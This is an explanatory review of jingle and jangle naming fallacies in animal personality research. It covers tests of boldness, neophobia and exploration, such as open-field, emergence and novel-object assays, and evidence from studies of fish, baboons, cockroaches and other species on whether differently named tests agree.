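# Jingle and jangle fallacies in tests of boldness, neophobia and exploration

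## The traits, the standard tests and the two naming errors

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. Psychologists coined both terms for mental tests. Animal behaviour researchers adopted them because their own field has a small set of quick tests, a small set of trait names such as boldness, neophobia and exploration, and no settled rule for matching names to tests. The same errors can arise wherever researchers name a score after a trait, including in recent work that scores language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, for "agreeableness" and "power-seeking".

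In *Animal personality*, Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2013) reviewed how researchers define and measure personality traits across species. They asked whether researchers who set out to test the same trait in different animals are measuring the same thing and, if not, what that means for comparisons between their studies. They concluded that the usual methods risk misclassifying traits. Psychologists had faced this problem decades earlier, and Carter and colleagues wanted to bring their tools to behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour evolves and how it serves animals in their surroundings.

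### Personality, traits and the single score

Research on animal personality begins from the observation that some behavioural differences between individuals last. Behavioural ecologists had long looked for the best average strategy in a population and treated these differences as noise around it. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, use "personality" and "temperament" as synonyms for behavioural differences between individuals that hold over time, across situations, or both. The behaviour itself may change. If every bird in an aviary grows more cautious with age, the birds still have personalities in this sense as long as the cautious ones stay more cautious than the rest.

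A trait is a way in which individuals differ consistently, such as boldness or aggressiveness, and its label is the word for it. Even the word "trait" means different things in different fields. Carter and colleagues point out that behavioural ecologists use it for an aspect of behaviour that they have measured and that is usually repeatable, while psychologists use it for something more abstract that underlies the behaviour. For example, Réale and colleagues count nursing and nest building as behavioural traits, but a psychologist would simply call them behaviours.

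The usual evidence that a score reflects something lasting is its repeatability, the share of its variance that is due to lasting differences between individuals. A behaviour that can change from one moment to the next varies at two levels, as *Terminology use in animal personality research* sets out. Individuals differ in their averages (among-individual variation), and each individual also departs from its own average from one occasion to the next (within-individual variation). In symbols:

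repeatability = V(among) / [V(among) + V(within)]

Repeatability runs from 0 to 1. If the variance among individuals is 30 and the variance within them is 70, repeatability is 0.3. Estimating it takes at least two tests of each animal. A low value can mean that each animal behaves erratically or that the test makes all of them react alike. Tests of reactions to novelty are hard to repeat because the situation is not quite new the second time. Réale and colleagues cite great tits that explored an unfamiliar environment faster in the second test, especially when it came soon after the first. High repeatability shows only that the animals differ consistently in whatever the test measures, and does not identify what that is.

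Researchers often let one score stand for a whole trait, partly because measuring more takes a lot of work. Psychologists take many measurements and see which go together, but Toms, Echevarria and Jouandot (2010), in *A Methodological Review of Personality-Related Studies in Fish*, note that this needs many subjects, tight experimental control and detailed recording. Researchers therefore often settle for one or two traits. The questions ecologists ask are another reason for using a single score. For example, someone who wants to know whether bold fish disperse further needs a boldness figure for each fish, which they can get from a single timed trial.

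The definitions also contribute to the naming errors. Réale and colleagues proposed, as a working rule, that researchers define each trait by the ecological situation in which they measure it, so a single reading in one risky situation looks like a measurement of boldness. But they also urged researchers to take more than one measure of each trait and check whether the measures agree. They compared a trait to a bird's body size, which an ornithologist can gauge from the wing, the tarsus (the lower leg), the beak or the body mass.

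### Five standard tests

Most of the disputed scores come from five kinds of test. Procedures vary between laboratories, and some of the variations may change what the test measures.

In the open-field test, the experimenter introduces an animal to an open arena, usually an unfamiliar one, and records what it does. With rodents, the record may include how far the animal travels, how long it rears on its hind legs, how often it sniffs, and how much it defecates and urinates. Calvin Hall used defecation as a sign of emotionality in 1934. With fish, observers also record freezing. In the forced-entry version, the experimenter puts the animal into the arena and gives it no way out. In the free-entry version, the arena connects to a home cage or refuge, and the animal chooses whether and when to enter. Drawing on earlier work with this test, Carter and colleagues consider free entry more likely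 to measure voluntary exploration and forced entry more likely to measure fear or anxiety.

The novel-environment test is a modified open field that may contain new things, or familiar things in a new arrangement. Observers take much the same measurements in both tests. A related apparatus, the hole-board, has holes into which a rodent can put its head, and the score is the percentage of time it spends doing so. Researchers also use the test names inconsistently. Toms and colleagues observe that Sergey Budaev used "novel environment" for a procedure that others call an emergence test.

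In the novel-object test, the experimenter introduces an unfamiliar object, often close to food, and times how long the animal takes to approach it or how long it stays in contact. In one of the fish studies reviewed by Toms and colleagues, Wright and colleagues (2003) recorded how much of a ten-minute period each zebrafish spent within one and a half body lengths of the object. A later study by the same group also measured how long each fish took to first enter the zone around the object and how many times it entered. Coleman and Wilson (1998) instead classed pumpkinseed sunfish as bold if they approached a threatening object or let it come within five centimetres, and as shy if they retreated at once. Réale and colleagues advise running the test in the home cage, because in a strange arena the animal reacts to the arena as well as to the object.

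An emergence test starts with the animal in a shelter, and the main score is latency, the time it takes to come out. If the area outside is open and unfamiliar, the test is close to a free-entry open-field test. In another version, the experimenter startles the animal in its own cage and times how long it takes to come out again or resume what it was doing. Small choices in design and scoring affect what the latency measures. Fraser and colleagues (2001), working with killifish from Trinidad, counted a fish as having left its refuge when half its body had crossed the edge, and they separately timed how long it took to cross the gap to a refuge on the far side. Harcourt and colleagues (2009) put food at the other end of the tank, so their measure combined leaving cover with feeding in the open. James Burns, who has analysed the method, regards emergence time as the outcome of a conflict between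 shyness and the urge to explore.

Some tests measure how an animal responds to a threat. The experimenter may place a predator, or a model of one, at one end of a tank and count how often the subject approaches to inspect it. Bell (2005) simulated a predator's strike on sticklebacks, then timed how long each fish took to resume feeding and how long it fed. Other researchers treat people as the threat and record whether an animal fights or bites when handled, how readily it enters a trap, or how long it stays in tonic immobility, a rigid state resembling feigned death.

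### What counts as boldness

Boldness is one of the traits that behavioural ecologists measure most often, and Carter and colleagues think it may be the one with the least agreed definition. Broadly, it means a readiness to take risks, but researchers disagree about how novelty fits into the definition.

One tradition follows research on people, where shyness and boldness describe a person's first reaction to unfamiliar events. On this view, a shy animal flees, retreats or goes quiet when it meets something strange, and a bold one approaches to investigate. Toms and colleagues conclude that "novelty is key" to studying the trait. Coleman and Wilson define boldness as a tendency to take risks, especially in novel situations. Réale and colleagues (2007) instead define it as the reaction to a risky situation that is not new, and put reactions to anything new in a separate category.

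They proposed five headings in all:

- Shyness–boldness covers the reaction to any risky situation, such as a predator or a human, provided that the situation is not new.
- Exploration–avoidance covers the reaction to a new situation, including new places, new food and new objects.
- Activity is the animal's general level of movement, which researchers should preferably measure where nothing is risky or novel, since it can interfere with scores for boldness and exploration.
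- Aggressiveness is hostile behaviour towards members of the same species.
- Sociability is the reaction to the presence or absence of others of the species, leaving aggression out.

Réale and colleagues deliberately treated neophobia, the avoidance of what is new, and neophilia, the attraction to it, as components of exploration rather than as separate categories. They reasoned that natural selection acts mainly on how soon an animal makes contact with the new object or food, while the mixture of fear and attraction behind the delay interests people who study mechanisms. They also wanted terms that make no claim about an animal's inner state, and some definitions of neophobia refer to fear. The resulting category is broad. Exploration ordinarily means behaviour that gathers information about an unfamiliar place or object, but a bird that stays at the far end of its cage and gathers little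 information also receives a score on the exploration–avoidance scale.

The rival definitions can give the same act different names. Wilson and colleagues (1993) set unfamiliar wire traps for pumpkinseed sunfish and classed the fish that explored them and got caught as bold, and those left behind as shy. Réale and colleagues also list readiness to enter traps as a measure of boldness, except that the time an animal takes to enter a trap for the first time can serve as an index of exploration. Similarly, they say that the novelty of an open field should wear off after many trials, and the test can then be said to measure boldness instead of exploration. They concede that the two traits may be hard to separate with only one or two trials.

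Another problem with novel-object tests is that new objects can be frightening. When Réale tested eastern chipmunks with a small ball, they kept foraging without exploring it, and some pushed it aside to reach the seeds underneath. A pair of wool socks, also new to the chipmunks, produced longer delays, which varied from one chipmunk to the next. The socks' shape and structure may have suggested a predator. If so, the longer delays were partly a response to risk, and "exploration" may not be the right word for them.

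Many researchers never chose between the definitions. Toms and colleagues grouped fish studies by how they defined boldness. Three tables covered the more ecological work, with one each for response to a novel object, response to a novel environment, and response under risk. A fourth table held studies closer to psychology in method. Most of these did not define boldness in advance. The researchers ran several tests, used statistics to find which measurements went together, and in some cases then named one of the resulting clusters boldness.

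Réale and colleagues offered their five categories as a working tool, open to revision once enough species had been studied. The terms still became widely used. *Broader horizons for animal personality research* says they gave the field clearer aims and methods, but argues that researchers should now look beyond the five categories and choose traits to suit each species' ecology.

### From "jingle" and "jangle" to animal tests

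The jingle fallacy, the older of the two terms, comes from educational and mental measurement. Wikipedia credits the psychologist Edward Thorndike with introducing it in *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904), where he criticised the assumption that identical labels imply identical meaning. The jangle fallacy followed in Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), which set "jingle" beside "jangle" in a section on measuring achievement and intelligence. The concern arises naturally there because a pupil's marks on an achievement test might largely reflect what an intelligence test measures, or vice versa.

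Jack Block revived the two terms in 1995 in a critique of the five-factor model, which sorts human personality into five broad dimensions. Block held that the two errors "waste scientific time" and are not confined to personality psychology. He argued that the jingle fallacy suggests agreements that do not exist, while the jangle fallacy produces redundant concepts, sometimes because researchers do not know the older work. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reproduces the passage.

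Samuel Gosling's 2001 review of animal personality extended the concern to research on other species. Réale and colleagues cite it for the observation that researchers measure the same trait by different methods and use the same method for different traits. In their own abstract, they complain that similar traits have different names (the jangle fallacy) and different traits have the same name (the jingle fallacy). Carter and colleagues cite Gosling and Block when they introduce the terms, and they add an example in which avoiding one fallacy risks the other. If researchers label both the novel-object test and the open-field test "exploration", but the open-field test was a forced one and measured anxiety, they have committed a jingle fallacy. Giving each test its own trait name would avoid this but risk a jangle fallacy, because both names may refer to one trait.

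The sources agree closely on what jingle means but differ on jangle, usually without noting the difference. Carter and colleagues describe jangle as two labels that measure the same *trait*. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, similarly describes it as differently named constructs or measures that measure the same concept. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, instead describe it as different labels for the same *measure*. Their example is the questionnaire statement "I finish whatever I begin", which can appear as a measure of "grit" in one place and of "conscientiousness" in another.

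Reading the methods sections can be enough to show that two laboratories used one measure under two names. It takes more to show that two different tests capture one trait. Both tests have to be run on the same animals and the results have to agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and even agreement has more than one possible explanation. A jangle fallacy is best defined as assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ, whether the measures come from two tests or from the same test run twice. Using two names for one apparatus is not always a mistake, because an open-field trial yields several measurements, and the distance an animal covers may reflect a different trait from the time it takes to enter.

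Blötner, building on a guideline by Lawson and Robins, recommends describing the evidence for a jingle or jangle fallacy as weak, moderate or strong, because two concepts can be closely related without being identical. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that organisational psychologists concentrate on jangle and neglect jingle, partly because redundant concepts are fairly easy to detect with standard statistics. Jingle has had more scrutiny in animal research, where several teams have given the same individuals two or more tests of "boldness" and found that the scores disagree.

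Two invented studies show both errors. In the first, a laboratory catches sixty guppies from a stream, times how long each takes to leave a shelter for an unfamiliar tank, and calls a short time "boldness". It reports that bold guppies disperse further. In the second, another laboratory working on the same stream sweeps a model heron over each guppy, times how long the fish takes to resume feeding, and also calls a short time "boldness". It runs the same shelter test too, but calls a short time "exploration" and reports that exploratory guppies disperse further.

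A reviewer who combines the two papers commits the jingle fallacy if she pools the two sets of "boldness" scores because they share a name. The second laboratory's own data show that the fish quickest to leave the shelter are no quicker than others to feed after the heron has passed. She commits the jangle fallacy if she then writes that boldness and exploration each predict dispersal, because she is counting one result and its replication as two discoveries. She would have made the same mistake if the second laboratory had measured "exploration" in a free-entry open field, provided that the field and the shelter test measured the same trait, but she could not have detected it from the methods sections.

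## The jingle fallacy: tests of boldness that do not agree

Researchers who give the same animals two tests of boldness usually report the agreement between the scores as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that an animal's score on one test does not help predict its score on the other. Ecologists usually call 0.1 a small correlation, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a strong one. The sign depends on how the researchers score the tests. A latency gets shorter as boldness increases, so a negative correlation between a latency and a distance can still mean that the tests agree.

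The results range from no correlation at all to correlations above 0.9. Some of this spread depends on which tests the researchers compared.

### Guppies, baboons and damselfish

Burns (2008), in *The validity of three tests of temperament in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, gave guppies an open-field test, an emergence test and a novel-object test. He ran repeated trials to see how reliable each test was, then compared the tests with one another. Magnhagen, Wacker and colleagues (2014), in *Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies*, report that he found the open-field and emergence tests at least moderately consistent between runs and that behaviour in the two was correlated, but that the novel-object test did less well.

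Burns endorsed only the open-field test, which he considered a good test of "boldness and exploratory behavior", thus giving one test two trait names. He rejected the novel-object and emergence tests, at least for guppies and in the versions he had used. The emergence test correlated with the open-field test, but he thought its other problems outweighed this.

Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *How not to measure boldness*, tested 57 wild chacma baboons of both sexes and all ages, in two troops, over three years. They presented the animals with a stuffed puff adder, as a threat, and with an unfamiliar food, as something new. Researchers have used both kinds of test to measure boldness, but a baboon's response to the snake did not correlate with its response to the food.

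Even within the snake trials, two plausible measures of boldness conflicted. The baboons that showed the most alarm, and so counted as least bold, also inspected the snake longest. Researchers who study fish often treat inspecting a predator as a sign of boldness. A team scoring inspection would therefore have tended to label as bold the same baboons that a team scoring alarm would have labelled shy. Carter and colleagues suggested that the responses to the snake reflected anxiety, a separate trait. They proposed this after seeing a surprising result, and it needs a separate test, because a calm animal might also have good reason to keep watching a snake.

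The mismatch between responses to the snake and to the food is a jingle fallacy only for researchers who call both responses boldness. Réale and colleagues would classify the response to a predator as shyness–boldness and the response to a new food as exploration–avoidance, and under their scheme the two need not agree. Coleman and Wilson had already found a similar mismatch in pumpkinseed sunfish in 1998. They tested young fish with a threatening object and with a new source of food, and boldness towards one did not predict boldness towards the other. They concluded, in the subtitle of their paper, that individual differences "are context-specific".

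Tests can still disagree when risk and novelty have separate headings. Fox and colleagues (2009) found that how mountain chickadees explored an unfamiliar room did not predict how they explored a novel object, although Réale and colleagues place both tests under exploration–avoidance.

Beckmann and Biro (2013), in *On the Validity of a Single (Boldness) Assay in Personality Research*, examined the practice of scoring boldness from a single emergence test, which makes sense only if an animal that comes out quickly is also bold in other situations. They timed how long individual damselfish of two species took to leave a holding container for an unfamiliar environment. They then observed the same fish repeatedly in their home tanks, recording how active each fish was and how long it took to come out of shelter after a disturbance.

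The fish behaved very consistently in their home tanks, but their emergence scores did not correlate with either home-tank measure on the first, second or third observation. Beckmann and Biro also calculated an average home-tank score for each fish, allowing for differences in how quickly fish get used to a disturbance. These averages did not correlate with the emergence scores either.

Both latencies measure how long a fish takes to leave cover. The main difference is that the emergence test takes place in an unfamiliar, more stressful setting. If boldness is defined as a response to familiar risks, the home tank is the better place to measure it, and latency in the widely used emergence test did not predict latency there. However, each fish took the emergence test only once, and chance variation in a single trial can hide a real correlation.

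In *Quantifying personality in the terrestrial hermit crab*, Watanabe, Stahlman and colleagues (2012) timed how long each crab took to emerge from its shell in all four experimental set-ups. They ran repeated trials and classed each testing situation as a measure of either shyness–boldness or exploration–avoidance. The crabs were consistent when they faced the same situation again, but latencies from different situations meant to measure the same trait correlated only in some cases.

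Every score was a latency to emerge, so differences in what the researchers recorded cannot explain the missing correlations. Watanabe and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds groups of measurements that vary together. The groups suggested that the crabs' behaviour might be specific to each testing situation and not reflect general traits.

### Twelve measures and survival on a reef

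White, Meekan and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Measures of Boldness and Their Relationships to Survival in Young Fish*, ran their tests in the sea and recorded which animals survived. They caught young lemon damselfish off Lizard Island, on the northern Great Barrier Reef, just as the fish were ending their larval life in open water. At that age the fish had no experience of reef predators. Divers placed 92 of them, one at a time, on small patch reefs, blocks of coral about 30 centimetres across from which they had removed all other fish. They then ran four tests, which yielded 12 measures of behaviour:

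- **Release.** The divers let the fish out of a bag 10 centimetres from the patch reef and timed how long it took to reach the coral, up to a limit of 60 seconds.
- **Activity.** After at least 20 minutes under a protective cage, they removed the cage and watched the fish for three minutes. They recorded how often it fed, how far it swam, how high on the reef it stayed, and its average and greatest distances from the reef.
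- **Harmless object.** They placed a few joined Lego blocks 10 centimetres from the fish and recorded its nearest and average distances from them over a minute.
- **Threat.** A diver thrust a pencil towards the fish. The divers recorded how near the pencil came before the fish fled, how far it fled, how long it took to return, and an overall reaction score from 0 for a fish that hid to 3 for one that carried on.

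Three divers scored the first 59 fish at the same time so the team could check whether observers agreed before comparing the tests. They agreed well on most measures, but the reaction score varied too much between divers. In most trials, their estimates of distance swum differed by an average of 12 centimetres, when the average fish swam only 17.5. White and colleagues dropped both measures and merged some of the others, for example combining the two measures of distance from the reef into one called exposure. This left seven behavioural scores.

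Of the 21 pairs among the seven scores, only two correlated significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Fish that fed more ventured further from the reef (0.61) and returned sooner after the pencil thrust (−0.35). Feeding and venturing out were measured in the same three minutes of observation, so only the second correlation links two different tests. The distance a fish kept from the Lego correlated at 0.14 with its release time and at 0.30 with the time it took to return after the threat, but the latter correlation was no longer significant after the correction.

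The release test can also be read in opposite ways. White and colleagues treated a quick move to the coral as bold because the fish was entering an unfamiliar place. But the coral was also the nearest cover, so a frightened fish had reason to hurry there too. Magnhagen and colleagues released gobies in the middle of a bare tank and scored a quick swim to the edge as shy.

White and colleagues had predicted that the novel-object and novel-environment tests would not vary together, and the correlations seemed to support this. But when they compared eight models that they had specified in advance, the one in which all the scores varied independently fitted far worse than the best ones. In another model, a single underlying factor influenced all the scores, and in the remaining six it influenced only some of them. Four models fitted about equally well, including the one in which the factor influenced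 every score, and each explained about half of the variation and covariation in the scores. The team concluded that the tests all relate to an underlying boldness but are not interchangeable.

The case for a common boldness factor is weaker than the model comparison suggests. The factor best explained feeding rate and exposure, which were scored in the same observation period and correlated at 0.61. It had little influence on some of the other scores. For example, a fish one standard deviation higher on the factor differed by only 0.15 standard deviations in its height on the reef. The factor may mostly describe how much a fish feeds away from cover, and the other tests may be only weakly related to it.

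The divers then checked each reef twice a day for about two days. By the end, 42% of the fish had disappeared. White and colleagues assumed that predators had taken them, because newly settled fish in the area almost never move to another reef. To see which measures predicted survival, they compared the twenty highest-scoring fish on each measure with the twenty lowest. Larger fish survived better (p = 0.007), and so did fish that ventured further from the reef (p = 0.035). Fish that reached the coral quickly on release also tended to survive better, but this result was not quite statistically significant.

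Greatest distance from the reef was no longer a significant predictor when the team entered it into one regression with body size and release time. Only size had a significant effect, and the p-value for distance was 0.75. The regression classed 63% of the fish correctly, only slightly better than the 58% achieved by guessing that every fish survived. The team tested so many behavioural measures that a single p-value of 0.035 could easily be due to chance. White and colleagues nevertheless list distance from shelter alongside size as a predictor of survival.

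A researcher who used only one of these measures could have reached very different conclusions about boldness, depending on which one they chose. Using greatest distance from shelter, they might have concluded that bold fish live longer. The correlation with survival was 0.00 for feeding rate and 0.09 for distance from the Lego, so either measure would have suggested that boldness makes no difference to survival. Earlier work on young reef fish, which White and colleagues cite, had even found that fish venturing further from the reef died more often.

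### Studies in which the tests agree

The most thorough evidence of agreement comes from male two-spotted gobies, which are small marine fish. Magnhagen and colleagues caught 48 males on the Swedish coast in summer 2009, half in the middle of the breeding season and half near its end. They gave the fish four tests over about nine days and repeated each test at least once.

Two of the tests were standard. In the emergence test, a fish spent half an hour in a shaded compartment with gravel and artificial seaweed. The experimenters then lifted a divider and filmed the fish to see whether it entered the bright, bare compartment on the other side. In the open-field test, they released it in the centre of a bare tank and filmed it for ten minutes. They combined five measurements from each of these tests into one boldness score.

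The other two tests took place in the fish's home tank. Catch time was how long an experimenter took to net the fish. Freeze time was how long the fish stayed still after food splashed into the water, a disturbance that Magnhagen and colleagues compare to a tern's dive.

All six correlations between the four tests were significant and in the same direction. Fish that emerged quickly also tended to venture into the middle of the open field, move again sooner after the splash, and be quicker to catch. The correlations ranged in size from 0.35 to 0.44. Magnhagen and colleagues call them strong, but they are medium by the usual benchmarks. At 0.4, one test accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the rankings from another, so many gobies that look bold in one test look average or shy in another. However, repeat runs of the same test correlated at between 0.41 and 0.80, and this limited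 repeatability restricts how strongly different tests can correlate.

Some of this agreement may come from the design. The mid-season fish were bolder than the late-season fish in the open field and moved sooner after the splash, so combining the two groups would produce some correlation between those tests even if they did not agree within either group. This cannot explain the correlations with the emergence test, where the groups did not differ significantly. But the experimenters netted each fish just before its emergence and open-field tests, so the fish's condition then could have affected both scores.

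None of the four goby tests used a novel object, so their results are compatible with those of Burns, who also found a correlation between emergence and open-field behaviour but had trouble with the novel-object test. By contrast, White and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues (2007) for a strong correlation between time to emerge and readiness to inspect a novel object in another species of the guppy's family.

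Stanley, Mettke-Hofmann and Preziosi (2017), in *Personality in the cockroach Diploptera punctata*, compared an emergence test with a startle test. In the emergence test they timed how long a cockroach took to put its head, and then its whole body, out of a dark tube. In the startle test they suddenly removed the lid from the cockroach's dish, exposing it to bright light, and timed how long it took to move its antennae, move its head and start walking. Every emergence latency correlated with every startle latency, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 in 24 juveniles and 0.29 to 0.43 in 63 adults.

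The correlations between the two boldness tests are lower in adults than in juveniles, but they are better evidence that the tests share something specific. In juveniles, the startle latencies also correlated with scores for exploring the arena, at absolute values between about 0.40 and 0.67, so the two boldness tests correlated with each other hardly more strongly than one of them did with a test of exploration. In adults, the boldness tests still correlated with each other, but the startle latencies' correlations with exploration were mostly weaker, at absolute values between about 0.03 and 0.32, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

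Several newer studies include similar pairs of tests but call one "boldness" and the other "exploration". When the scores agree, the researchers report a behavioural syndrome, a correlation across individuals between two distinct traits. *Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish* (2023) reports the strongest correlation. It measured boldness by how long a fish took to emerge from sand, and this latency had a correlation of −0.94 with exploration, so more exploratory fish emerged sooner. This among-individual correlation compares the animals' lasting levels of each behaviour, with momentary fluctuation removed, so it is usually stronger than a simple correlation between two scores. *Aggression, Boldness, and Exploration Personality Traits in the Subterranean Naked Mole-Rat* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores from a boldness test and an exploration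 test.

*Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream* (2023) gives an among-individual correlation of 0.58 between exploration and boldness, but the interval runs from −0.58 to 0.93. The two scores could therefore agree closely, be unrelated, or run in opposite directions.

*Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats* (2025) reports three tests on 43 bats. Novel-object scores correlated at 0.47 with novel-environment scores and at 0.67 with scores from a third test, which the researchers used to measure boldness. The novel-environment and boldness scores correlated at only 0.24, which was not significant. If the researchers had used only two of the tests, their conclusion about whether such tests agree would have depended on which two they chose.

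### Which pairs agree, and how far the studies compare

These correlations between tests of boldness should be higher than correlations between tests of different traits, such as boldness and aggression. Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, in *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* (2012), combined published correlations among activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking in more than fifty vertebrate species. The average of 105 estimates, one per study, was 0.26. They found signs that null and negative results often went unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.20.

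By that standard, the goby and cockroach tests agree better than tests of different traits usually do, but the baboon tests and Beckmann and Biro's damselfish tests do not. The comparison is rough because some researchers would call both risk-taking and exploration "boldness", so the average may include correlations between tests that they would give the same name.

Grouping the results by the tests involved makes them look less contradictory.

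| Tests compared | Clear agreement | Weak, uncertain or no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence and open field | Guppies (Burns); gobies, 0.39 (Magnhagen and colleagues) | None among these studies |
| Emergence or open field, and recovery from a fright | Gobies, 0.35 to 0.44 (Magnhagen and colleagues); cockroaches, 0.29 to 0.68 (Stanley and colleagues) | Two damselfish species (Beckmann and Biro) |
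| Novel object and an unfamiliar place | A relative of the guppy (Brown and colleagues); bats, 0.47 (*Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats*) | Guppies (Burns); chickadees (Fox and colleagues); lemon damselfish, 0.14 (White and colleagues) |
| Novel object or food, and a threat | None among these studies | Baboons (Carter and colleagues); sunfish (Coleman and Wilson); lemon damselfish, 0.30 before correction (White and colleagues) |

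Emergence and open-field tests have the best record of agreeing with other tests, and both score an animal as bolder if it moves out into an open, unfamiliar space. Novel-object tests agree with other tests less reliably. *Novelty at second glance* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that animals' responses to novel objects are strongly repeatable, especially over short intervals, so poor repeatability is unlikely to fully explain the weaker agreement.

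General activity may explain part of the pattern. A second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviors with implications for behavioral syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2013), covered 81 papers and separated the results by pairs of traits. Activity correlated at 0.35 with exploration of a novel environment, but at only 0.07 with exploration of a novel object. An animal that moves about a lot will tend to leave a shelter sooner and cross more of an open field, but it will not necessarily approach a strange object. Emergence and open-field tests may therefore agree partly because both reflect activity, which would not make either one a good measure of boldness.

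Both meta-analyses also found higher correlations when researchers ran the two tests in the same place, such as the same room or aquarium. Beckmann and Biro compared an unfamiliar environment with a home tank, while Stanley and colleagues ran both of their tests in small laboratory containers. This difference in set-up could explain part of the contrast between their results.

Even studies of one species can disagree. Burns had a mixed result with guppies, but *Behavioral types as predictors of survival in Trinidadian guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2010) reports a single consistent syndrome across four contexts. In the 2012 meta-analysis, correlations between traits ranged from 0.04 to 0.81 across eight populations of three-spined sticklebacks, and from −0.22 to 0.57 across five populations of great tits. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic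 correlations* (2015) covers a natural population over eight years. The average correlation between avoiding novelty and taking risks was 0.16, but correlations between the behaviours varied considerably from year to year.

Tests of boldness can agree at one age but not at another within the same species. Smith and Blumstein (2012) cite a study of fishing spiders in which boldness carried over between contexts in adults but not in juveniles. They also cite work on dumpling squid, whose boldness could differ between contexts throughout development. White and colleagues tested fish within days of their arrival on the reef, whereas Magnhagen and colleagues tested breeding males. The difference between the weak correlations in one species and the medium ones in the other might therefore reflect the ages of the fish as much as the tests.

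These differences make it unsafe to average the studies into one figure for how well boldness tests agree. Published results may also be unrepresentative. Garamszegi and colleagues found few null results in research on syndromes, where a correlation is the exciting finding. In studies that check whether two boldness tests agree, a missing correlation can be the more striking result, so null results could be overrepresented.

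## The jangle fallacy: one test or one trait under several names

Researchers commit the jangle fallacy when they count differently named scores that measure the same thing as evidence about different traits. A list of the names used for one test does not by itself prove the fallacy, because three different situations can produce such a list.

Two laboratories may take the same measurement and name it differently. If both time how long a quail takes to leave a shelter, one may call a short time "boldness" and the other a long time "fearfulness". Comparing their methods sections shows that the score is the same.

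Two laboratories may also run different tests whose scores reflect a single trait, which their methods sections will not reveal.

A single test may also reflect several traits, which Carter and colleagues call overlap. A rat may cover little ground in an open field because it is sluggish or frightened, so a researcher studying activity and one studying fear can both have good reason to use the test. Giving the test two names is not a fallacy in that case, but neither researcher can treat the distance covered as a pure measure of one trait.

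### Names for the standard tests

Carter and colleagues collected examples of what researchers have used each standard test to measure. *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks* (Rudolfová, Petrásek and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar variety in work on rodents. Rodent researchers also use the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, and record how long the animal spends in each type of arm.

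| Test | What researchers have used it to measure |
|---|---|
| Open field | Emotionality, fear, anxiety, activity, exploration, boldness, and gregariousness when the arena holds more than one animal |
| Novel environment | Exploration–avoidance, activity |
| Novel object | Boldness, exploration, neophobia, neophilia |
| Emergence | Boldness, fearfulness |
| Elevated plus maze | Boldness, exploration–avoidance, anxiety |

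The names of the tests overlap too. Carter and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Brown and Braithwaite as an example of both an open-field test and an emergence test.

The table overstates the problem, because one apparatus yields many measurements. Calvin Hall called rats emotional if they moved little and defecated a lot. A researcher who uses the open field to study activity measures how far the rat travels, which is a different score. Hall's name for his score also gained some independent support. Carter and colleagues cite a 1973 study that measured defecation together with physiological responses to the open field. In their view, it validated defecation as a measure of emotionality.

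The fallacy is clearer when the measurement stays the same and the name changes. Researchers have called emergence latency both boldness and fearfulness, and swimming has also had two names. *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks* (2014) describes two five-minute trials that recorded how long each fish spent moving and how far it swam. It calls the scores "exploration" when the tank was new to the fish and "activity" on the third day, when the tank was familiar.

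Réale and colleagues advise measuring activity where nothing is new. If a study measures how far fish swim in a familiar tank and again in a new one, calling the first "activity" and the second "exploration" may be justified. But if the same fish swim furthest in both trials, the word "exploration" adds little. Garamszegi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.35 between activity and exploration of a novel environment. This suggests that the two usually differ, although chance variation in each test would lower the correlation even if both tests measured the same trait.

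A single trial can even produce two scores with different names. In *The bold and the sperm* (2019), each guppy started in a small refuge at the centre of a circular arena. Its boldness score was the time it took to emerge, and its exploration score was the time it then spent moving around the arena. Yet the paper interprets both scores as signs of a willingness to take risks in unfamiliar open spaces. If that is correct, "boldness" and "exploration" are two names for one trait in this study.

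Other fish researchers classify the same behaviour differently. *Size doesn't matter, sex does* (2014) measures boldness as the time a fish takes to leave a shelter for a new environment. *Bold-shy personality traits of globally invasive, native and hatchery-reared fish* (2023) describes a test in which fish could swim through a hole in a partition into a new area. The researchers called the test "exploration" but used it to score boldness, because they expected bolder fish to go through sooner.

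A keyword search for "boldness" could miss studies that call emergence latency "fearfulness", and a search for "exploration" would mix studies of how long fish take to enter a new area with studies of how far they swim once inside.

### Novel objects: a repeatable score without a settled name

The naming problem is best documented for the novel-object test. In *Novelty at second glance*, Takola and colleagues analysed 254 estimates of repeatability (how consistently individual animals respond to novel objects) from 113 studies. The average was 0.47, with 0.52 in studies spanning up to about a month and 0.44 in longer ones. For comparison, Rudolfová and colleagues cite an average of 0.37 for personality traits in general.

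The estimates varied widely between studies, even within one species. The novelty of the object (whether experimenters used the same one twice), the time between trials and the interaction between these factors together explained only 3% of this variation. Takola and colleagues suspect that unknown details of the testing conditions matter more.

Takola and colleagues also found that the name researchers give the trait depends largely on whether food is present. When the object is near food, most researchers call the trait neophobia. When there is no food, they call it shyness–boldness, exploration–avoidance, neophobia or neophilia. Takola and colleagues recommend more specific names that distinguish tests near food from tests in neutral settings.

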